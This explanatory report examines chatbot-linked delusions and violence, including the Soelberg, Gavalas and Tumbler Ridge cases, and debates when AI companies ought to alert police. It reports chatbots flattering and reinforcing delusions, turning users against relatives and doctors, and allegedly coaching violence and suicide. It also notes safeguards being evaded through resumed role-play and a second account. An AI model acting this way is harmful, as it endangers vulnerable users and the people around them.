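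The chatbot more clearly affected his care. He refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department, citing the chatbot's advice. It told him that his awakening could "look like mania or psychosis" from outside, which gave him a reason to discount what his partner and doctors said. Staff then wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Some of the chatbot's advice was sensible, such as a warning not to leave his job without a plan when he wanted to become a musician. After he recovered, he put the same prompt into a different language model, which suggested he talk to a doctor.

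For the 19-year-old described in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026), the illness plainly came first. When he entered treatment, he already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. His parents helped with his medication and noticed that he was becoming more secretive. After that, he spent more evenings with the chatbot, which was a sign that treatment was not working well and perhaps part of the reason.

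The girl, by contrast, began using the chatbot long before her symptoms appeared. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports that her parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages going back three months, while her confusion and strange behaviour had lasted only seven days. But she also had a fever and a cold, and an infection can cause sudden confusion, so doctors investigated her physical health thoroughly.

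The review article *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that evidence of this kind cannot establish that chatbots cause or even worsen psychosis. That is correct as a matter of proof, but it would be too cautious to doubt the worsening in every case where a patient turns down medication and gives a chatbot's advice as a reason.

### Applying the two views to the named cases

Alex Taylor's case fits amplification, since his father described two serious diagnoses and Taylor was not taking medication. Tom Millar, another Ontario man whom Milton interviewed, also had an earlier diagnosis, post-traumatic stress disorder, which he developed after working in prisons. He first used ChatGPT for help with a compensation claim. In 2025, ChatGPT praised his theory of the Big Bang. He quarrelled with his family, applied to become pope and spent time in a psychiatric ward.

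Irwin's case is harder to classify. According to the complaint from Tech Justice Law Project, he used ChatGPT almost entirely for work until April 2025, then talked to it about physics and his feelings, and by mid-May had not slept for days. The psychiatrist who saw him on 18 June diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". This sequence suggests that ChatGPT started the illness. But the complaint also quotes a note ChatGPT had saved about him, which mentions a "severe emotional low" after a five-year relationship ended at Christmas, and inventing things during "deep depression". His family knew about the break-up and could easily have blamed it for later changes.

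The chatbot alone does not easily explain his relapse on 28 June. The complaint says he had been away from ChatGPT for about two months when he returned to it on 26 July, and he told The Wall Street Journal that he had deleted it from his phone. If both statements are right, he was not using it when he became delusional again. ChatGPT may have set off an illness that then continued without it, or he may have had a mood disorder that would have appeared anyway. According to the complaint's dates, he returned to ChatGPT one day after he went back into hospital, and it greeted him as "you glorious maniac".

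Brooks's case best supports the idea that a chatbot can start a delusion. He had no known mental illness, his beliefs appeared after he began the conversation about pi, and he gave them up within an evening once he had a credible contradiction. But that quick recovery, and his asking more than 50 times whether he was wrong, suggest that he may have been badly misled rather than psychotic. His brother could not have told the difference from outside.

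Relatives usually have to act before anyone can tell which came first. Lack of sleep is the most useful sign for them because it appeared in Irwin, Brooks and three of the four published cases, and it can worsen an existing illness or help bring on a new one. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) lists disrupted sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people among the changes that may come before a marked breakdown. A sister who learns that her brother has been up for three nights with a chatbot has good reason to get him to a doctor that day, and to tell the doctor about the chatbot in case he doesn't.

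## Violence toward others: what relatives and police knew

Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks believed they had made great discoveries. Stein-Erik Soelberg and Jonathan Gavalas also heard from their chatbots that people close to them were enemies. In August 2025, Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in the house they shared in Old Greenwich, Connecticut. That September, Gavalas took knives to a storage facility near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck, but no truck came. He died by suicide on 2 October.

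Other people might have learned of the danger because the person had long been in trouble known to the police, stated the delusion openly, or prepared for the act.

### Soelberg's police record

The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025) draws on 72 pages of police reports, nearly 23 hours of videos that Soelberg posted online, and interviews with friends and neighbours. The police reports are the best evidence of what others knew, because officers wrote them before the killing. The table combines these reports with the arrests listed in Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man’s Delusions*.

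| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| From late 2018 | Numerous people reported him for threatening to harm himself or others, disorderly conduct and public drunkenness | The police and the callers |
| 2019 | He attempted suicide, and his former wife sought a restraining order | The police, a girlfriend and a court |
| July 2019 | Police charged him after a report that he had rammed parked cars; the owner of one had a protective order against him | The police |
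| December 2024 | He told a childhood friend that he had a "connection to the divine" | The friend |
| February 2025 | Police arrested him for drink-driving | The police |
| March 2025 | Someone reported him for screaming in public | The police |
| From May 2025 | The chats he posted became increasingly delusional | Anyone who watched |

The police therefore knew that the man drank heavily, had tried to kill himself and sometimes frightened people. They may not have known that he thought he was under surveillance, because their last record before the deaths dates from two months before his chats became much worse. He had been out of work since 2021, so he also had no employer who might have noticed warning signs.

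Soelberg's troubles began about four years before ChatGPT existed, so the chatbot can at most have made them worse. His own estate, which has also sued OpenAI, likewise dates his decline from 2018, according to Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*.

### What his mother and friends noticed

Adams told friends that she wanted her son to move out. A week before the killing, she had lunch with her college roommate, Joan Ardrey, and seemed cheerful after a cruise. When Ardrey asked about Soelberg, Adams gave her a look and said, "Not good at all." She was clearly worried, but the remark does not show whether she was afraid of him.

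Mike Schmitt, a childhood friend, had tried to get Soelberg help. When Soelberg spoke of his connection to the divine, Schmitt said he couldn't believe it. Soelberg ended the friendship, so Schmitt was no longer in touch when the delusions got worse. The daughter of Joann Mirone, a next-door neighbour, saw Soelberg arguing with someone and told her mother not to let Soelberg into her house, apparently because she thought he might be dangerous.

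ChatGPT treated Adams's ordinary reactions as evidence against her. Soelberg was suspicious of a printer they shared because it blinked when he walked past. ChatGPT told him to disconnect it, move it to another room and write down what his mother said if she got angry. It called her anger at his switching the printer off "disproportionate" and typical of someone protecting a surveillance device, and it seems never to have suggested that she just wanted to use the printer. According to the complaint by Adams's estate, quoted in The Independent, ChatGPT described her as either a knowing conspirator or someone acting under "internal programming or conditioning".

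Adams could hardly have known that complaining about a printer was risky. Her grandson Erik, Soelberg's son, said that ChatGPT had isolated his father "completely from the real world", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft face suit over woman's murder by ChatGPT-using son* (2025). Soelberg still lived with his mother and met other people, but this contact no longer corrected his beliefs, because the chatbot could reinterpret whatever his mother did.

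### The videos anyone could watch

Soelberg first posted about AI on his Instagram account, "Erik the Viking", in October 2024. In July 2025 he uploaded more than 60 videos to Instagram and YouTube, most showing his conversations with ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal did not have his full chat log, so the conversations it quotes apparently came from what he had posted. A viewer could therefore have learned that he accused his mother and a friend of hers of trying to poison him through his car's air vents, and that ChatGPT answered, "I believe you."

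That accusation was more alarming than his talk of unnamed people spying on him, because his mother lived in the same house. In one of his last videos, less than a month before he died, he also told the chatbot that they would be together "in another life". His earlier suicide attempts made that remark a sign of suicide risk.

Old friends, neighbours, relatives and staff at the two platforms could have seen these posts. The Instagram account was public and still online after the estate sued in December. The Wall Street Journal does not say who watched the videos while Soelberg was alive, or whether anyone reported them to the police or the platforms.

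Viewers had good reasons to do nothing. The videos ran to many hours, much of what he typed was incoherent, and none of the quoted passages contains a plan to hurt anyone. Someone who saw one clip might have taken it for a performance or a hobby. The psychiatrist Keith Sakata recognised common themes of psychosis in the posts, but he reviewed them for a newspaper after two people had died.

Soelberg could also cite an assessment from ChatGPT if anyone questioned his sanity. He had asked for it because he wanted an objective third party, and it rated his risk of delusion "near zero".

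OpenAI said that ChatGPT had encouraged him to contact outside professionals. The newspaper found that it had suggested contacting emergency services about the supposed poisoning. That advice treated the poisoning as possible, but it might still have helped, because a paramedic who came to the house would have heard what he believed about his mother. But the estate alleges that ChatGPT also identified police officers and emergency technicians as his enemies.

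It is unclear whether Soelberg ever told ChatGPT that he meant to kill his mother, and the estate says OpenAI has refused to produce the complete logs. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) reports that police found the bodies two days after the deaths, when a neighbour asked for a welfare check. The medical examiner ruled the deaths a homicide and a suicide. Because Soelberg is dead, no criminal trial will produce a judgment on his state of mind like the one in Chail's case. The civil suits are the most likely place for witnesses such as Schmitt and Ardrey to give evidence under oath.

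### Gavalas and the alleged missions

Gavalas was 36 and lived in Jupiter, Florida. The account of his last two months comes mainly from the lawsuit his father, Joel, filed in March 2026, and from chat transcripts that The Wall Street Journal read for an article that To Vima republished as *Gemini said they could only be together if he killed himself*.

He started using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for things like video games and shopping. On 12 August he switched to its voice mode, which responds to emotion in the user's voice, and told Gemini it was "way too real". He named it Xia, and by September it was calling him its husband. According to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, the complaint alleges that Gemini told him federal agents were watching him and his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

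According to the complaint, Gemini sent him to the storage facility in late September to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot for it to use as its body. It allegedly told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" there and destroy the evidence. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he went in tactical gear. On 1 October Gemini sent him back for a medical mannequin, but the door code it gave him did not work. The next day it told him that they could be together only if he died, and started a countdown. He wrote that he was terrified and worried about what his death would do to his family.

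The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, describes these as missions that risked "mass casualty events". The quoted messages are evidence of a serious risk of violence, but the complaint does not include the full transcripts, so outsiders cannot tell what Gavalas expected to happen to a driver or bystanders. The public accounts mention only knives, which could not have caused the explosive collision the complaint describes but could easily have killed someone. *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, by Mekelburg, Metz and Arroyo, quotes the lawyers as writing, "Luckily, no truck arrived." That seems right, since nothing else is known to have stood in his way on the first trip.

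### What his father noticed at home and at work

Joel Gavalas was both a close relative of Jonathan Gavalas and his employer. Joel owned a consumer debt-relief business, where Jonathan had risen to executive vice president and ran daily operations. They also often made pizza together on Sunday afternoons. Few observers in any of these cases were better placed to notice warning signs.

Joel knew that his son Jonathan was estranged from his wife. Jonathan had also told him that he talked to Gemini about becoming a better person, and once said it had convinced him that AI can be real. Joel found this odd but not alarming. In 2025 such a remark could have sounded like an opinion about technology, and Blake Lemoine had made a similar claim while working at Google. To recognize Jonathan's remark as a warning sign, Joel would have needed to know that his son considered himself married to the chatbot.

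The clearest change came at work in late September, when Jonathan suddenly quit and said he planned to do something different. This seemed out of character, because he and Joel had recently been to a trade show and talked about opening another office. Nobody has published the exact date, but it was around the time of the first trip to the storage facility. If Gemini had already told Jonathan that his father was a spy, that could explain the resignation. Jonathan's marriage was also ending, which gave Joel a more ordinary possible explanation.

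Jonathan then stopped communicating with Joel, who called his former wife, Jonathan's mother, and told her something was not right. They went to the house and found their son dead behind a barricaded door. About two weeks later, Joel searched Jonathan's computer and found the chats, which filled 2,000 printed pages.

Joel gave his account from memory, after he had decided to sue. It is fairly credible because it includes a detail that does not help him, his son's remark about AI. His business should also have records of the resignation.

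The Miami Herald found public records of a domestic violence charge against Jonathan, which Joel's description of a "rough patch" does not convey. The charge concerned an altercation in January 2025, allegedly on the night his wife announced the divorce. A few months later, the couple stopped paying their mortgage. Jonathan's father and lawyer say he had no known history of mental illness. The charge was an allegation, but it was a more direct sign of possible violence than anything Joel describes seeing at work.

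### Google's reply

Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The company also says that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, but that its models "are not perfect". A representative told the Miami Herald that the conversation was fantasy role-playing.

The transcripts partly support Google. Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model role-playing, sometimes tried to end the conversation, and referred him to a hotline during their last one. But the story resumed each time. According to the complaint, when he asked whether this was a role-playing experience, Gemini answered "No". The story also used real companies and addresses, and Edelson argues that finding a real building helped convince Gavalas. He acted on the story, driving 90 minutes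 with knives, so it matters little that Gemini's side of it began as fiction.

The complaint says that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and never restricted it. Edelson told O'Brien that it was not clear whether the most alarming conversations ever reached a human reviewer. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports that Google asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026. Google's argument, which does not depend on what Joel or anyone at Google noticed, is that the claims are about what Gemini said rather than how Google designed it, and that they raise free-speech questions under the First Amendment.

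### Who had which sign

| Sign | Soelberg | Gavalas |
|---|---|---|
| Long-standing trouble known to police | Six years of reports, including threats, suicide attempts and two arrests | One domestic violence charge, about eight months before his death |
| Open statement of the delusion | Hours of public videos, some accusing his mother | A remark to his father that AI can be real |
| Preparation for the act | None in the public accounts | Two trips to the storage facility, at least the first with knives, and photographs of knives sent to Gemini |

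Many people could see that Soelberg was ill and angry, but no known purchase, journey or message showed that an attack was near. Gavalas, by contrast, made preparations that police would have taken seriously, but as far as the public accounts show, he described them only to Gemini. Chail, who bought a crossbow and had no criminal record, was more like Gavalas.

Because of this difference, an outsider would have needed to connect the police record with the videos in Soelberg's case, but to read the chat or notice the knives in Gavalas's.

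### What police may do about a strange belief

American police can arrest a person when they have probable cause to believe that he has committed a crime. Threatening to kill someone can be a crime, and so can approaching a person who has a protective order against you. Believing that a printer is spying on you is not a crime, and neither is saying so on Instagram. The Greenwich police arrested Soelberg several times under rules like these, for what he had done rather than what he believed. They charged him over the damaged cars and the breach of the protective order in 2019, and over his driving in 2025.

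Police can also take a person to hospital for an emergency psychiatric examination even if the person has committed no offence. In Connecticut, an officer needs reasonable cause to believe that the person has a psychiatric disability, needs immediate care, and is either dangerous or "gravely disabled", which roughly means unable to meet basic needs. Florida's Baker Act also requires a risk of serious harm, and recent behaviour has to support any fear of violence or suicide. In both states, a hospital can generally hold the person for up to 72 hours. A relative can ask a court to order an examination, but has to show the same kind of danger.

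Such laws reflect a limit that the US Supreme Court set in 1975, in *O'Connor v. Donaldson*. Kenneth Donaldson's father thought his son had delusions and asked for him to be committed. Florida then kept Donaldson in a mental hospital for nearly 15 years, though there was no evidence that he had ever been dangerous. The court held that a state cannot confine someone merely for being mentally ill if that person is not dangerous and can live safely in freedom, alone or with help.

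Donaldson's case is a strong argument for requiring more than a strange belief before the police can detain someone. Many people wrongly think someone is watching them, and very few of them attack anyone. If a belief were enough, the police could detain many harmless people, and families might hesitate to call for help. But some people make no threat before they act. Nobody has reported that Soelberg threatened his mother, so a rule that requires a threat might not have protected her.

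The law left some room to act in his case. Suppose a former classmate had watched the July videos and told the Greenwich police that he accused his mother of poisoning him, lived with her and talked of joining a chatbot in another life. An officer could have added the suicide attempts and the earlier reports of threats. Together, these facts might have justified an examination, or at least a visit in which someone spoke to Adams alone. If the classmate had reported only that he thought people were spying on him, the officer would have had little to go on.

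Even so, the result of a visit would have depended heavily on the conversation at the door. Officers found Zane Shamblin able to chat about video games, and left. Soelberg might have seemed just as composed, or he might have told officers about the printer. A visit can also be dangerous, as Alex Taylor's death shows, particularly when the person already sees the police as enemies.

Joel Gavalas had much less to report. On the day his son resigned, he could have told the police that his adult son had left his job and was getting divorced. They might have agreed to check on him, but nothing Joel describes would have let them detain him. If Joel had known about the first trip to the storage facility and reported it, the police would probably have had grounds for an examination, because his son had taken weapons to meet a truck that did not exist.

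Police and courts have more evidence to act on when a person acts on a delusion against someone else. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a lawsuit by an anonymous woman who says her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous. He allegedly sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. If so, the recipients had dated documents that she could take to a judge to request an order to stop him, without having to prove what he believed.

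## What the chatbot company saw: the Tumbler Ridge shooting

It is unclear whether anyone at Google read Jonathan Gavalas's most alarming messages, but OpenAI employees did read Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In June 2025, about a dozen of them debated whether to call the police about Van Rootselaar, who lived in the small town in northern British Columbia. The company banned her account but told nobody outside. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

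### From the flag to the second account

OpenAI has confirmed the main steps, so this part of the account is fairly reliable. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, described them in a letter to Canada's AI minister about two weeks after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company decided that the user had broken the rules but that the case didn't meet its threshold for passing a user's details to the police. That threshold was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

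Most of what is known about the staff debate comes from anonymous sources who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*, they said that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that some staff urged leaders to alert the police. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* adds that others doubted the case met the standard for doing so. The first family to sue claimed that about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk and suggested calling the police, according to Courthouse News' *Family claims OpenAI ignored warning signs ahead of Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. The Journal's version is more believable, because there would have been little to debate if the employees had all agreed.

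The danger in June was not imminent in the ordinary sense, because the attack came eight months later, so the managers may have applied their rule correctly. But the rule was designed for someone about to act and was a poor fit for someone who dwells on violence for months first. Chail spent most of a year on his plan, and for most of that time his attack was not imminent either.

Van Rootselaar learned from the ban that OpenAI had noticed her, but nobody who could have helped or stopped her was alerted. She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users did not detect. The company found it only after police released her name.

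### The dispute over who decided

Thirty people who were at the school during the shooting, including students and teachers, sued OpenAI on 2 September 2026. They allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices Tumbler Ridge. They also allege that the global affairs team overruled the investigators (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Chris Lehane, a political strategist, leads that team, which handles public relations. One plaintiff, a teacher, alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified it.

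The teacher's lawyers make this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff thinks is true but cannot yet prove directly. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and said the investigators report to Kwon. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not deny that some of the investigators wanted to call the police.

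A second Wall Street Journal report, in May 2026, suggests another explanation. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* retells the Journal's account of a meeting in the summer of 2025, where staff reviewed about ten cases to agree on when to contact the police. The investigators wanted to report users far more often, but the legal team argued for more privacy, a view that Altman had reportedly also expressed inside the company.

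A better rule might be enough to prevent another case if managers faithfully applied a strict one, but if they were worried about publicity, they could make the same decision under any rule. OpenAI's internal records of the review would probably show which explanation is right, but they are not public.

### What the police and others knew

Others besides OpenAI had reason to worry. The table combines details from CityNews, Financial Express and The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny*.

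| Observer | What they knew or could have seen | What they probably lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Local police | Several visits to the home over mental health; guns that officers removed and the household later got back | The chats |
| OpenAI | Several days of violent scenarios | The police visits and the guns |
| Roblox, an online gaming platform | A game she had made about shooting people in a mall | The chats and the police visits |
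| Readers of her posts | Psychiatric diagnoses, drug use, a house fire, an interest in mass shooters | Her identity, in many cases |
| Her mother | Presumably the police visits and the guns | The chats |

The Roblox game had seven visits, and Roblox removed it the day after the shooting. Her posts were more revealing, but they were spread over several sites. On Reddit she listed her diagnoses and wrote that she had burnt her house down while taking drugs. On a site devoted to gore, a user believed to be Van Rootselaar described violent videos as addictive. Someone reading the posts on one site would not have known about those on the other, and people who post such things rarely say where they live.

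If OpenAI had called, the police could have considered the chats alongside their own records. An employee in San Francisco might have taken the chats for a teenager's grim fiction, but an officer in Tumbler Ridge could have looked up the name and found several mental health visits and a record of guns in the house. The police had the authority to go back and ask about the guns, but without the chats they may have had no new reason to.

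British Columbia's government goes further in its lawsuit against OpenAI, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is plausible, but nobody can yet show it. The outcome would have depended on how officers responded, and at least once before, they had either decided that the household could have its guns back or failed to prevent it. It is also unclear whether the shooter used those guns. Narcity's *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* reports that the RCMP's commissioner, Mike Duheme, refused in September to release information about the firearms while the investigation was open. Several media companies have gone to court to get it.

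### What the chats allegedly contained

In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones published excerpts that it said came from Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. The magazine alleges that ChatGPT first declined to discuss an attack, but then described one vividly and made it sound feasible. Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* notes that the magazine did not describe its sources. A second article in November alleges that ChatGPT gave further praise and practical help, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). If the excerpts are accurate, ChatGPT encouraged her by making violence seem more attractive and achievable.

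The worst of the published exchanges apparently come from the second account. The employees who met in June could not have read them, so it would be unfair to judge their debate by exchanges published 15 months later. But the September article also says that OpenAI banned the first account because she had discussed attacking a famous real shopping mall. That would count against the company, since a real target makes a threat more credible. Her Roblox game also had a mall in it, though neither company was in a position to connect the two. She attacked a school instead, but a report to the police would still have led them to her.

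Outsiders should soon be able to check the excerpts. On 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions, including of advice about weapons. OpenAI had argued for keeping them sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation, but the judge answered that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She also wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". If Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT this before the ban, OpenAI's reviewers may have known they were dealing with a troubled teenager.

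### The apology, the lawsuits and the inquest

The Next Web (2026) reports that Altman apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April, 72 days after the shooting. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. OpenAI had already conceded in O'Leary's letter that it would refer the same account to the police if it found the account today. But OpenAI had changed its criteria since June 2025, so this does not quite amount to admitting that staff broke the rules in force then.

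The family of Maya Gebala filed the first lawsuit in British Columbia in March 2026. Van Rootselaar shot Gebala, a 12-year-old, as she tried to lock the library door. In April, Gebala and the families of six other victims sued in California. They accuse OpenAI of failing to warn the police and of aiding the shooting. Gebala's complaint also alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts", as quoted by Michigan Public.

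The 30 lawsuits filed in September followed a failed mediation. Eby said OpenAI had walked away from the mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* reports that the province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school and mental health services, and to publish the chat logs.

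OpenAI has filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the victims' cases, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). It has also asked for the cases to move to Canada. *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) reports the company's argument that the police officers, mental health providers and school officials are all in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel them to testify. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports the province's reply that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's records of its review, is in the United States. There is evidence in both countries because people in both saw warning signs, so one set of witnesses will be hard to reach wherever the trial takes place.

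An inquest may be better able to bring the two together. British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, announced one in early March. Its purpose is to establish facts, not to assign blame. A jury of five to seven people will hear witnesses in public and make recommendations. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* lists the inquest's subjects, which include artificial intelligence, how Van Rootselaar got the weapons, and mental health care in remote areas.

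Baidwan gave no start date, and in late September Duheme was still writing about what the RCMP would do if the inquest called its officers. Western Standard's *BC chief coroner announces independent inquest into Tumbler Ridge shooting* reported that the provincial Conservatives had wanted a full public inquiry, which they thought would uncover more. They have since won power, and the decision on an inquiry now belongs to their leader, Lorne Doerkson, who was due to take office as premier on 20 November. Niki Sharma, the outgoing attorney general, called on him to confirm that he would continue the lawsuit.

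### How OpenAI's rules have changed

OpenAI still uses the words "imminent and credible risk", but it now requires less evidence of one. O'Leary writes that a user may pose such a risk without having discussed "the target, means, and timing" of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review each flagged conversation in context, along with patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. Only a few cases reach that investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

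Alerts to relatives have changed too. None of the measures in the table existed when OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar.

| Introduced | Who gets an alert | When |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | A parent who has linked accounts with a teenager | The system and human reviewers see possible signs of acute distress |
| May 2026 | A contact whom an adult user has named | Reviewers see a serious concern about suicide |
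| Announced October 2026 | A parent who has linked accounts with a teenager | OpenAI pauses the teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence |

Parents with linked accounts are also notified when a teenager breaks the rules on violent threats, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. Such an alert might have reached Van Rootselaar's mother, who lived with her and could have acted the same day. But they would have had to link their accounts beforehand. Parents also can't see the conversations, so her mother would have learned only that she had broken a rule and might still have underestimated the danger.

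CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that Common Sense Media found in October 2026 that ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, when teenage accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Although those findings do not cover violence, they are a reason not to rely on the newer alerts until someone outside the company has tested them.

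ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation with any user who appears fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. But the user can then move to another chatbot, as Van Rootselaar moved to another account, and OpenAI can't see their conversations there.

### How many users OpenAI reports

Before the shooting, OpenAI made about 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources. In the third quarter of 2026, it made more than 200. At that pace it would make over 800 in a year, more than 25 times the upper end of the earlier range.

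The increase is too large to be an accident of counting, but its causes are unclear. The looser criteria probably explain much of it. OpenAI may also have more users, better detection or more reviewers. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. The company also did not say which countries' police received the reports, how many concerned a particular victim, or how many led to an arrest. OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots.

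OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* separately lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. These figures count the times authorities contacted OpenAI, not how often the company alerted them on its own initiative.

### The case for reporting more users

Some referrals have led the police to people who seemed dangerous. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, describes a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often visited. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the local investigators who arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said that he had never owned the guns he claimed to have bought, so he may not have been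 close to acting, but few people would want OpenAI to have kept quiet.

He had named a victim, a place and a deadline, so even the old threshold would probably have covered him. Van Rootselaar's case is the better argument for lowering the threshold. Several people who read her messages thought them dangerous, but under the rule, the missing date counted for more than their judgement. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called the decision not to refer her "a missed opportunity".

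Several threat assessment specialists say in Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026) that serious cases involving chatbots are becoming more common, though few have ended in an attack. Their evidence comes from confidential investigations, so nobody else can check it. One of them cautioned that a shooter's motives usually have several sources, so chatbot use in a case does not prove that the chatbot caused the violence.

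Another reason to involve the police earlier, which does not depend on the company judging well, is that they can find out whether there are guns in a user's house. OpenAI can see what the user writes but cannot check for guns. If a company waits until the chats alone prove that an attack is near, it loses the chance to combine them with what others know.

### The case against

Privacy is the most general objection. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned in The Straits Times against turning AI companies into "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". She expects the intrusions to affect already marginalised groups most. People also have many innocent reasons to write about violence. Alex Taylor first used AI to write a dystopian novel, and a lower reporting threshold could lead companies to refer many novelists to the police.

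The company had a narrower worry, saying in February 2026 that it tries not to over-enforce its policies because an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. Visits can go much worse than that, though distress alone may sound like a weak excuse beside eight deaths. Head Topics' *Chase de Balinhard Inquest Begins* covers the death of a 15-year-old boy with autism in Surrey, British Columbia. He called emergency services himself and said he had a revolver and meant to kill himself. Officers shot him dead after he pointed what turned out to be a pellet pistol at them. The police watchdog found that the shooting was legally justified and that none of the officers who tried to apprehend him had training related to autism. No chatbot was involved, but a company that reports a suicidal or frightened teenager may set off the same kind of encounter.

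One case from the meeting in 2025 involved a Texas teenager who had spent hours role-playing a shooting at his own school with ChatGPT and had uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, though the company had reported a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning an attack. As far as its employees know, the Texas boy has not hurt anyone. That doesn't make the decision a good one, because a map and a gun are much stronger evidence than a violent story, and he might have turned out differently. Still, someone reading only the chats could not have told him apart from a future attacker. Because attackers are so rare, a lower threshold for reporting will catch many more people like him than like Van Rootselaar.

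Users like Sophie Rottenberg might also stop confiding in chatbots. OpenAI said in August 2025 that, out of respect for users' privacy, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, according to TGRT Haber's *ChatGPT ile konuşanlar dikkat! 'Bazı' konuşmalarınızı polise bildirdiğini itiraf etti*. People considering violence have no such assurance, so they may keep quiet. Some would switch to a language model running on their own computer, where no company could see their messages.

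Therapists' experience suggests that people would not stop confiding altogether. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens, and Californians still go to therapy. But a therapist can explain the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment, and can respond to a threat by seeing the patient again the next day. A chatbot company has no such relationship with its users, most of whom have probably never read its policy.

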